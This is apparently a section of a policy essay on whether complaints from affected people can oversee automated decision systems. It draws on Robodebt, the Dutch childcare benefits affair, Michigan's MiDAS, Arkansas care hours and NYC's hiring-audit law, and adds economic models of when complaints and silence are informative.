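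Insurers mostly describe AI as a way to approve requests. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports on a survey of 93 health insurers by state regulators. For individual plans, 52 companies were using or considering AI to approve prior authorization requests, and nine were using or considering it to deny them. The survey did not cover Medicare Advantage. These numbers are also less reassuring than they seem, because AI may influence denials without issuing them. If an insurer's software approves the easy cases and passes the rest to a doctor, the insurer can truthfully say that AI denies nobody, but the doctor knows that each case they receive is one the software declined to approve.

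The Senate report describes a December 2022 meeting at which a UnitedHealthcare working group explored whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. The report shows only that the company explored the idea. A company could use such predictions to correct its mistakes before anyone had to complain, or to deny care to the people least likely to object. This matters for fire-alarm oversight because an operator that could predict complaints well could avoid them without treating people any better.

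UnitedHealth patients could see a denial the day it came, but those who suspect the company's software, nH Predict, have had a hard time proving that it was the cause. Former customers and their families sued in November 2023, after STAT's investigation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgment, but not its data, rules or source code. The court postponed deciding whether the software makes coverage decisions at all. In August 2026, almost three years after the suit began, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, as the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows, and the court had not ruled on what caused the denials.

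### Robodebt and complaints that changed little

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can notice a wrong, complain in large numbers and still not stop it. The scheme compared the earnings that welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency with those that employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, so the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

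Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six months of the year. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which the student correctly reported earning nothing. The system would treat this as undeclared income and raise a debt, unless the student could find old payslips to disprove it.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Most could see the debt and knew who was demanding it. But The New Daily (2023) reports that when the government dropped almost 200,000 outstanding reviews in 2022, about 73,000 of the people concerned had never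 learned that they were under review.

The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to the royal commission that investigated it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the use of averaging in individual cases, and other members followed. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, according to The Canberra Times. Instead it accepted the losses and, in the commission's words, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The rulings helped the people who had won them, but the department kept sending the same kind of letter to everybody else.

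The commission also found that Christian Porter, the minister responsible for a time, had misled the public about the rate of complaints and about whether the scheme was lawful, according to another article in The New Daily (2023). It thought the scheme, which years of complaints did not stop, would probably have ended if Porter had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017.

Robodebt only partly supports the case for police patrols, though. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the scheme also survived several inquiries by oversight bodies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined it in 2017, and the royal commission later concluded that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Court cases ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded before the Federal Court that one woman's debt was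 unlawful, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

### The Dutch parents who did not know about the risk model

Dutch parents caught up in the childcare benefits affair could also see what they owed, but not how the tax authority had selected them for checking. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with high scores. Being a foreign national could raise the score. The staff did not know why an application had scored highly, so they could not have told a parent.

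What followed came mostly from humans applying harsh rules. A parent who couldn't show they had paid their full share of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and the total could reach tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at about 26,000, and later official counts were much higher. The model did not select all of them, because investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency.

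Many parents did object, but they mostly lost because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's reading of the law. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families. After that, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, along with two members of parliament, kept public attention on the case.

These complaints were about the repayments, and they could succeed without anyone learning about the model. A mother with a Turkish passport whose file lacked one receipt might have suspected prejudice, but the letter mentioned only the receipt, which really was missing. She could not have known that a Dutch mother missing the same receipt was less likely to be checked. The Dutch data protection authority could examine the tax authority's systems, and in July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use,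 it concluded that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, many people did not see the decision against them. The state's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent the person multiple-choice questions. If no answer arrived within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, plus interest.

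The agency often put the questions in an online account, which people had stopped checking once they found work, or mailed them to an old address. Some people learned that the agency had accused them of fraud when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. By then the 30-day deadline for an appeal had usually passed.

A trade union and a legal center sued in 2015, and that year the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone. It then reviewed 22,427 of these findings and acknowledged that about 21,000 (93%) were wrong. The public learned this figure more than three years after the launch. An inspector who re-decided 20 randomly chosen findings in the first month would almost certainly have noticed the high error rate.

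A deadline also nearly defeated the claim for damages. A Michigan appeals court dismissed it because the claimants had not given notice within six months of the fraud findings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court revived the case, ruling that the six months began on the day the state took a person's property. That rule works much better for hidden decisions, because people notice missing wages even if they never saw the letter. The state agreed to settle for $20 million in 2022.

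### Arkansas, where the alarm worked

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

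Dobbs and others contacted Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued. During the lawsuit, its lawyers learned that the vendor had mistakenly left diabetes out of the calculation and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling rested on the state's version of the Administrative Procedure Act, the kind of law McCubbins and Schwartz expected alarms to depend on.

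Several things made this alarm easier to raise than the others. Dobbs could compare the new decision with the old one, and because her condition had not improved, she had good reason to think that something was wrong. A rejected job applicant has no earlier decision to compare with. Nurses assessed people at home, and when people asked why their hours had fallen, nurses told them that the computer had decided. The loss was too serious to ignore, and it recurred every day. The same few lawyers at a free legal service heard from many clients and realized that the clients shared a problem.

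Welfare recipients in Australia had some of these advantages too, including lawyers who took their cases and a tribunal that often agreed with them. The biggest difference was that the Arkansas judge's order applied to the rule, and so to everyone under it, whereas a ruling by the first tier of the Australian tribunal applied to one debt. The Arkansas alarm was still slow, as the judgment came about 28 months after the first cuts.

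### Where each alarm failed

| Case | What people could see | Main obstacle | Time until the fault came out or the practice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The denial, but rarely any role for AI | Appealing seemed not worth the effort | Role of AI still unsettled |
| Robodebt | The debt | Officials did not act on complaints | At least three years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The repayment, but not the risk score | Nobody could suspect the model, and courts upheld the repayments | About seven years |
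| MiDAS | Often nothing until the state took money | People did not know in time | About two years to stop, more than three to admit the scale |
| Arkansas | The cut and the computer's part in it | None was fatal | About 28 months |

The fault eventually came out in all four public-benefit cases, so they are little help in estimating how many faults are never discovered, and they probably make alarms look more effective than they are. The cases also involve governments, which must answer to courts, ombudsmen and parliaments in ways that a private employer does not.

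The public-benefit systems were also simple compared with modern AI. Robodebt relied on a division simple enough to do on paper, MiDAS compared records and applied fixed rules, and the Arkansas algorithm sorted people by their answers to a questionnaire. The Dutch risk model came closest to machine learning, but it only scored applications for staff to check.

A model's complexity hardly affects whether people can notice its decisions. That depends on what reaches them, such as a letter, a bill or nothing at all, and a debt notice looks the same whether simple division or a neural network produced it. The Dutch case had the most complex model of the four, and the system's role there stayed hidden longest, though four cases can't establish a trend.

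The older cases may make faults seem easier to prove than they are now. Carney could see what was wrong with averaging from a single file, and anyone who understood the mistake could recognize it in every other file. A modern model may wrong one person because of a gap in their employment and another because of unusual wording. Their complaints would not resemble each other, and a legal aid office that heard both might not realize they had the same cause.

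### Do people know that AI is involved?

People notice refusals. In a KFF poll from January 2026, a third of insured adults said their insurer had denied coverage in the past two years for care or medication their doctor had prescribed.

People know much less about where AI is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the UK for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). About 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar gap in the United States. Of the AI experts it surveyed, 79% thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves.

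American patients have few ways of finding out whether an insurer used AI to review their claims or requests for prior authorization. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) lists only a few states, such as Utah, that make insurers disclose this use. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans that federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules, so a state disclosure requirement might not cover them.

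Both AI surveys asked about general awareness, but fire-alarm oversight depends on people knowing whether software assessed their own case. Someone may know that employers use screening software and still be wrong about whether it screened their own application. A regulator with access to an operator's logs could measure this directly by asking a random sample of applicants whether they thought software had assessed them, then comparing their answers with the logs. Anyone who wrongly answered no might still complain about the outcome, but would have had no reason to complain about the software.

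## New York City's hiring law as a test of enforcement by complaint

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to tell job applicants when software will assess them and whether that software is biased. The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce it since July 2023. Researchers later searched for the notices and audits that employers should have published, and state auditors checked how the city had handled complaints and what its own inspections had missed. The law therefore allows a comparison of fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight under the same rules.

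### What employers have to do

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) delayed enforcement twice while it wrote detailed rules, and began on 5 July 2023.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, describes three duties for anyone who uses a covered tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion:

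- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the impact ratio, which is the figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8.
- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
- **Notice.** The employer must tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough.

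The employer in the payroll example would have to publish an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. Local Law 144 requires no action on the results, so the employer could then keep using the software, although other laws forbid discrimination.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. The law also gives applicants no right to sue.

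The guide excludes software that searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply, because the people it considers have not applied for a specific job. A woman whose CV the software ranked too low for a recruiter to see would therefore get no notice, even if the employer followed every rule.

### Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies

The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

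An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and work experience and a skills test 30% each, needs an audit. If it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the other two, it doesn't need one, even though the software is the same and most applicants would get the same answer.

The employer makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to file its reasoning with the city. Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone to challenge the judgment.

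### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. After an hour of training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

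| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The researchers drew the 391 mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. They also included employers they already knew had published audits, so the 5% figure may be too high for employers in general.

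The study can't show that the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, be using the software while it looks for an auditor, or be hiding an audit with bad results. Notices are even harder to judge, because employers can email them to applicants and the students did not submit applications.

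Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. They found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, and anywhere from none to all of those 253 could have been breaking the law.

The employers' replies did little to narrow this range. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

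Some evidence suggests that employers with bad results keep them private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the software.

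An employer could have a financial reason not to publish an audit. If violations are counted per tool per day, the maximum penalty for using one tool for a year without a published audit is $1,500 × 365, or $547,500. An employer that thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught would expect to lose about $5,500. But publishing a low ratio could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues say such suits can cost much more than the city's penalties. The one settlement they cite was for $365,000, which is less than the maximum penalty but far more than the expected $5,500.

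### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), a larger study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues for the FAccT conference on fairness in computing, also concluded that the audits are hard to find, and it examined their contents closely. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on the issue. The team spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

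In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the very low share in the earlier study, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. Employers therefore do publish some bad results. But none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, so nobody had published a result like the payroll employer's 0.67.

The published ratios can also be misleading, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women the software rejected, it selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If all 40 were women it selected, the ratio rises to 1.21. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below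 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

For tools that give scores, the law also has auditors report what share of each group scored above the median, a cutoff employers might not use. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

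Employers may also pool their data, so an audit on a company's website may contain very little data about that company's own applicants. Pooling can hide bias in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and one auditor made up the scores with a random number generator.

Some of the omissions appeared to break the law's rules. Employers must publish the date they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find it in 86% of the audits. Employers must also get a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, which would make a second audit unnecessary.

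### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement on 2 December 2025. The department received two complaints about automated hiring tools during the audit period, July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). About a year into enforcement, a department spokesperson had told Columbia News Service that there were none, according to its article *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

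The state's auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's hotline, with complaints. In 75% of the calls, the complaint never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that three of 12 calls succeeded. Hotline staff often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

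Lost calls can't be the main reason the city received so few complaints. If a quarter of complaints got through, the two received would mean that people made about eight. Twelve calls are too few to estimate that share precisely, but even if only one complaint in 20 got through, people would have made about 40 in two years, which is still very few for a city with so many job applicants.

Most people probably never called to complain, because each of the five conditions for a working alarm could fail. A notice on a careers page, among privacy policies and diversity statements, is easy to miss. The students clicked through about 17 pages per employer looking for notices and often found nothing. People who suspected that software had assessed them but found no audit couldn't tell whether the employer had broken the law or was exempt.

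Applicants might also not have known where to complain. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) handles missing audits and notices, while the city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination. A woman who thought software had rejected her because of her sex would need to go to the commission, but she would need to go to DCWP to report that the employer had published no audit. DCWP says it refers discrimination claims to the commission, but this helps only people who complain to DCWP.

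The effort would have gained her little, because she had no right to sue under the law and a penalty for the employer wouldn't get her the job. The department also asks people to include the name and type of the tool in their complaint. An employer that breaks the law by giving no notice has probably not told applicants what software it uses, so its applicants, who have the best reason to complain, are among the least able to provide those details.

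### When the city inspected the audits

DCWP also did some inspection of its own, reviewing 32 companies with published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. The city had not fully investigated these, and one company could have had several, so we can't conclude that 17 of the 32 had broken the law. But the gap is too large to be explained by disagreement over one or two borderline cases.

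DCWP could have followed its formal enforcement workbook and asked the city's technology office for help, but according to DLA Piper it did neither when it made these decisions. The problem was therefore partly that DCWP had inspectors check technical documents without the procedure or expertise they needed to recognize violations, as police-patrol oversight requires.

A better review of those 32 companies would still have missed most of the employers that mattered. DCWP took its list from work by Cornell and the ACLU, which had searched for employers that had published audits, so the review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. The list left out any employer that used biased software and published nothing, and all 253 employers without an audit in the Cornell study.

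To reach them, the city could randomly sample all employers that advertise jobs there and ask each one what software it uses and how much weight it gives the software's score. It could then check the answers through interviews and software demonstrations. It could also send matched pairs of applications, though these would test for discrimination, not for a missing audit. The state's auditors suggested a cheaper starting point. They searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that used or sold such tools.

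Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. But the state's auditors found that it had this power and rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt. The auditors' reading seems more plausible, since DCWP reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints about them. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the department, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

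Two changes to the law would make inspection easier. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool. With both changes, inspectors would still have to find an employer's scoring software, but if it had no registered audit, they could establish a violation without having to show how much weight the score carried.

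### The case for the employers and the city

Employers have reasonable complaints about the law. Many do not record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and the city doesn't let auditors infer them. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but most rent their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works. An employer that publishes an honest but unflattering audit gets no protection from lawsuits, while a competitor can avoid publishing one by deciding that it is exempt.

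Some employers posted audits while insisting that the law did not cover them, which suggests that at least a few preferred to be cautious. Columbia News Service reported that others stopped using the tools, even without enforcement. That removes any bias in the software, but applicants may not be better off, because human recruiters can also be biased and employers don't have to publish audits of them.

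The city's defense was mostly about resources. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the then head of DCWP told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had held public hearings and roundtables, sent guidance to business and community groups, and taken what she called "an education-first approach". She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

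DCWP told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. A small department does have to choose what to enforce, and checking hiring software might protect fewer people than pursuing unpaid wages. But DCWP had little basis for judging how common violations were, because most test complaints never reached it and its own review had missed most of the potential problems.

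### What has changed since the audit

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for staff who handle them, and a system for tracking each complaint from start to finish. It also said it would consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

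The department would not commit to finding out why so few people complain, setting up a process to look for violations nobody has reported, or fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had already found, although it said it might review some of them. The promises it did make would mainly improve how it handles the complaints and audits it sees, and would do much less about employers that publish nothing and whose applicants don't complain.

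The department has changed since then. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale, which expects more complex investigations based on data. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before an October 2026 City Council hearing on AI. A lack of resources is now a weaker excuse, but the new investigators will have to divide their time between hiring tools and other issues, including hidden fees, personalized prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

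The City Council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a separate bill to create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). Under the bill, which was sent to committee, the office would run and publicize an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties. People could then complain online instead of calling the hotline, which misdirected most of the auditors' calls.

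## What complaints and silence tell an overseer

New York City's consumer department received two complaints about hiring software in two years and told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That conclusion would be reasonable if wronged applicants usually complained, but not if they almost never did. An overseer that relies on complaints has to decide how much to trust the complaints it gets and how much a lack of complaints should reassure it. Political scientists and economists have modeled both problems, mostly for legislatures, courts and welfare offices.

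### When to believe a complaint

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models oversight when informants can lie. An agency proposes a new policy, and a legislator must accept it or keep the old one without knowing what the new one would do. An informant who knows tells her that the new policy is better or worse for her than the old one. A third party may then reveal the truth, and an informant caught lying is penalized. The legislator can also spend resources to find out for herself, which represents a police patrol in the model.

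Four things help an overseer learn from an informant: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone will check the message, shared aims, and actions that require somebody to give something up. Except in extreme cases, none of these is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, she learns nothing from the informant.

Suppose a software vendor tells a regulator that a rival's hiring tool discriminates against women. The regulator checks one such report in ten, and a vendor caught making a false report loses €500,000 of business, so lying costs €50,000 on average. The regulator can't be sure the report is true, but it knows that the vendor either told the truth or expected to gain more than €50,000 by lying. If it checked twice as many reports, that figure would double, so an overseer that inspects more can also believe more of what people tell it.

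Actions that take effort or money are informative because people don't usually take them over things they don't care about. In the model, the agency bears this burden when it proposes a change, so the legislator can infer that the change is not trivial. Lupia and McCubbins also describe burdens on informants, such as having to show a court that an agency's decision harmed them personally. This suggests that complaining shouldn't be too easy. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. With a one-click form, 50 of the wrongly refused and 150 of the others complain, so a quarter of the complaints are valid. With a form that takes an hour, 20 of the wrongly refused and 5 of the others complain, so 80% of the complaints are valid, but the alarm rate falls from 50% to 20%.

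The longer form helps only if people have some idea whether the lender wronged them. Lupia and McCubbins's informant knows what the policy would do, but a job applicant with a two-line rejection email doesn't know whether the software misread her CV. An hour-long form would therefore mostly select people with time to spare. An overseer that wants to discourage weak complaints should first make sure operators explain their decisions.

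Bawn, in a comment on the model, doubted that shared aims would help much. The groups that report to Congress are usually the winners and losers from a regulation, and they want more extreme policies than Congress, which has to compromise between them. But Congress generally knows which way each group leans. It is more likely to know what the Sierra Club wants from air quality standards than what the current standards achieve. Similarly, a regulator of hiring software can guess that a union wants fewer rejections and that vendors want fewer rules, and allow for both, but it may have little idea what the software does.

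Bawn also distinguished between organized and unorganized informants. Organized groups, unlike unorganized ones, have a reputation to protect and understand the agency's decisions without having to work to find out what happened. By this reasoning, a regulator should initially trust a legal aid office that brings it several cases a year more than it trusts a stranger. That is sensible, but it further disadvantages people with no organization behind them.

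### Errors that nobody reports

Even honest complaints may reveal only one kind of error. Prendergast (2003) points out in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that people complain when an official wrongly refuses them something, but not when one wrongly gives it to them. For example, a guilty suspect whom the police let go has no reason to complain.

Officials know that claimants complain about wrongful refusals but not about wrongful grants, so they have a reason to grant claims they think they should refuse. Suppose a benefits official judges claims correctly 80% of the time, and the overseer investigates every complaint but checks only 5% of granted claims. The official thinks a certain claimant doesn't qualify. If the official refuses the claim, there is a 20% chance that this is a mistake and that a complaint will expose it. If the official grants the claim anyway, the claimant keeps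 quiet, and the chance of getting caught is 80% × 5%, or 4%, a fifth of the risk of honestly refusing.

To remove this temptation, the overseer has to make the two risks at least equal:

share of unchallenged grants checked ≥ (1 − accuracy) ÷ accuracy × share of complaints investigated

If officials are right 80% of the time, an overseer that investigates every complaint must check 25% of the grants. If it investigates only half of the complaints, it needs to check only 12.5%. In Prendergast's model, the best policy is to ignore some valid complaints and inspect more cases where nobody has complained. In one example, the overseer ignores about 30% of valid complaints against officials who are barely more accurate than chance, and a smaller share against more accurate officials.

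Ignoring valid complaints is hard to defend to the people who made them, and many laws on AI-driven decisions give people a right to a response. The other half of the advice is easier to follow. Prendergast's result also applies only when people want something that the overseer thinks they shouldn't always have. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), an earlier paper of his, finds that complaints improve decisions when the two sides want the same thing.

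Cameron and Gordon reach a similar result for elected officials. Suppose an official is 70% sure that a new policy is right, but mainly wants to avoid bad news. The official will still keep the old policy if voters are more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as likely to hear about a mistake when the official adopts the new policy as when the official keeps the old one.

A company that uses software to make decisions may want fewer complaints. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 300 people a month. Of these, 200 belong to a group in which 10% of wronged people complain, and 100 belong to a group in which 1% do. The lender receives about 21 complaints. It then adjusts the software to reduce that number, and the software now wrongly refuses 50 people from the first group and 400 from the second. A regulator that ranked lenders by complaints would think this one had improved, because complaints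 fell to about nine, even though wrongful refusals rose to 450.

All of this can happen without the lender intending it. If the lender treats successful complaints as proof of error and retrains the software to avoid such errors, the software could learn to make fewer of the mistakes that people report and more of the others. It could wrongly refuse fewer people but approve more who can't repay, few of whom would complain when the money arrived. Or the lender could stop showing the loan to people it expects to refuse, who would then not see that a decision had been made.

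There is no public evidence that an operator has deliberately done this. The closest example is UnitedHealthcare's interest in predicting appeals.

### Too many alarms

Complaints can also lose their value if there are too many. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) models a higher court that decides which rulings of a lower court to review. The higher court can't see the facts of a case without a review, which takes resources, but it can see whether a judge on the lower court dissented. Real appeals courts, too, are more likely to review a decision if a judge dissented.

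The dissenting judge in the model never lies, because a review would reveal the truth, but honest dissents about small matters still cause trouble. Suppose a regulator spends €1,000 of staff time on each complaint it reviews. Correcting a serious wrong is worth €5,000 and correcting a minor one €200. If only people with serious cases complain, every review is worthwhile. If there are nine minor complaints for each serious one, the average review is worth (€5,000 + 9 × €200) ÷ 10, or €680, which is less than it costs. A regulator that can't tell serious complaints from minor ones in advance would do better to review none, and the person with the serious case would get no help.

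When people complain often, the operator has less to fear from each complaint and may behave worse than if they complained less. Beim and colleagues found that a lower court follows the law most closely when dissents are neither very rare nor very common. They also found that a judge who wants exactly what the higher court wants will still dissent too often, because the judge considers how review would affect the current case but not how another dissent weakens later ones.

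Two complaints in two years wouldn't cause this problem, but a regulator that covers every lender in a country could face it, especially if AI makes complaints easier to write. One remedy is to sort complaints by the fault they describe before reviewing any of them. Twenty minor complaints about the same misread date point to a fault that may affect thousands of people, so one investigation could be worth far more than €1,000. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems don't combine reports in this way and seem to have had little effect beyond individual cases.

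### What silence means

Suppose a regulator knows that an AI system of a certain kind is either bad, in which case it makes 2,000 wrongful decisions a year, or good, in which case it makes 100. One in five such systems is bad. A year passes without a single complaint about one of them. The chance that this system is bad is now:

P(bad given silence) = p(1 − a)^B ÷ [p(1 − a)^B + (1 − p)(1 − a)^G]

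Here *p* is the chance, before the year began, that the system was bad (20%), *a* is the alarm rate, and *B* and *G* are the numbers of wrongful decisions that a bad and a good system make. The term (1 − a)^B is the chance that all 2,000 people wronged by a bad system stay silent. The formula is Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability after new evidence.

If one wronged person in 5,000 complains, a bad system produces no complaints 67% of the time and a good one 98% of the time, so silence lowers the chance that the system is bad only from 20% to about 15%. If one in 200 complains, a bad system produces about ten complaints on average, so silence almost rules out a bad system.

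| Alarm rate | Complaints expected from a bad system | Chance that the system is bad after silence | Chance that it is bad after at least one complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.4 | 15% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 4% | 69% |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 0.002% | 39% |

The last column assumes that nobody complains about a correct decision. When people rarely complain about wrong decisions, the overseer can learn little from silence, but a single valid complaint is strong evidence against the system. When people complain more often, even a good system will get an occasional complaint, so the overseer has to count the complaints.

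Silence can be informative even when the alarm rate is low. If only 1 in 200 wronged people complains, the regulator can still recognize a bad system. This favors fire-alarm oversight, but only for systems that wrong many people. At the same rate, an employer whose software wrongly rejects 20 people a year would usually hear no complaints, however bad the software was.

Multiplying 0.995 by itself 2,000 times also assumes that each person decides independently whether to complain. If the operator never sent the notices, nobody had a chance to complain, and the regulator learns no more from 2,000 silent people than from one.

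Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operator failed to notify anyone. If 1 in 200 people who get the notice raise an alarm, a silent year leaves a 4% chance that the system is bad, about 2,000 times higher than before. Operators of bad systems may also be more careless about notices. If they fail to send them half the time, and operators of good systems fail 10% of the time, then after a silent year the chance that the system is bad is 16%, not much below the original 20%.

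Something like this happened with the fraud findings in Michigan. An overseer can guard against it with fairly little effort by asking a few of the affected people whether they received a notice, and by making test complaints, as New York State's auditors did.

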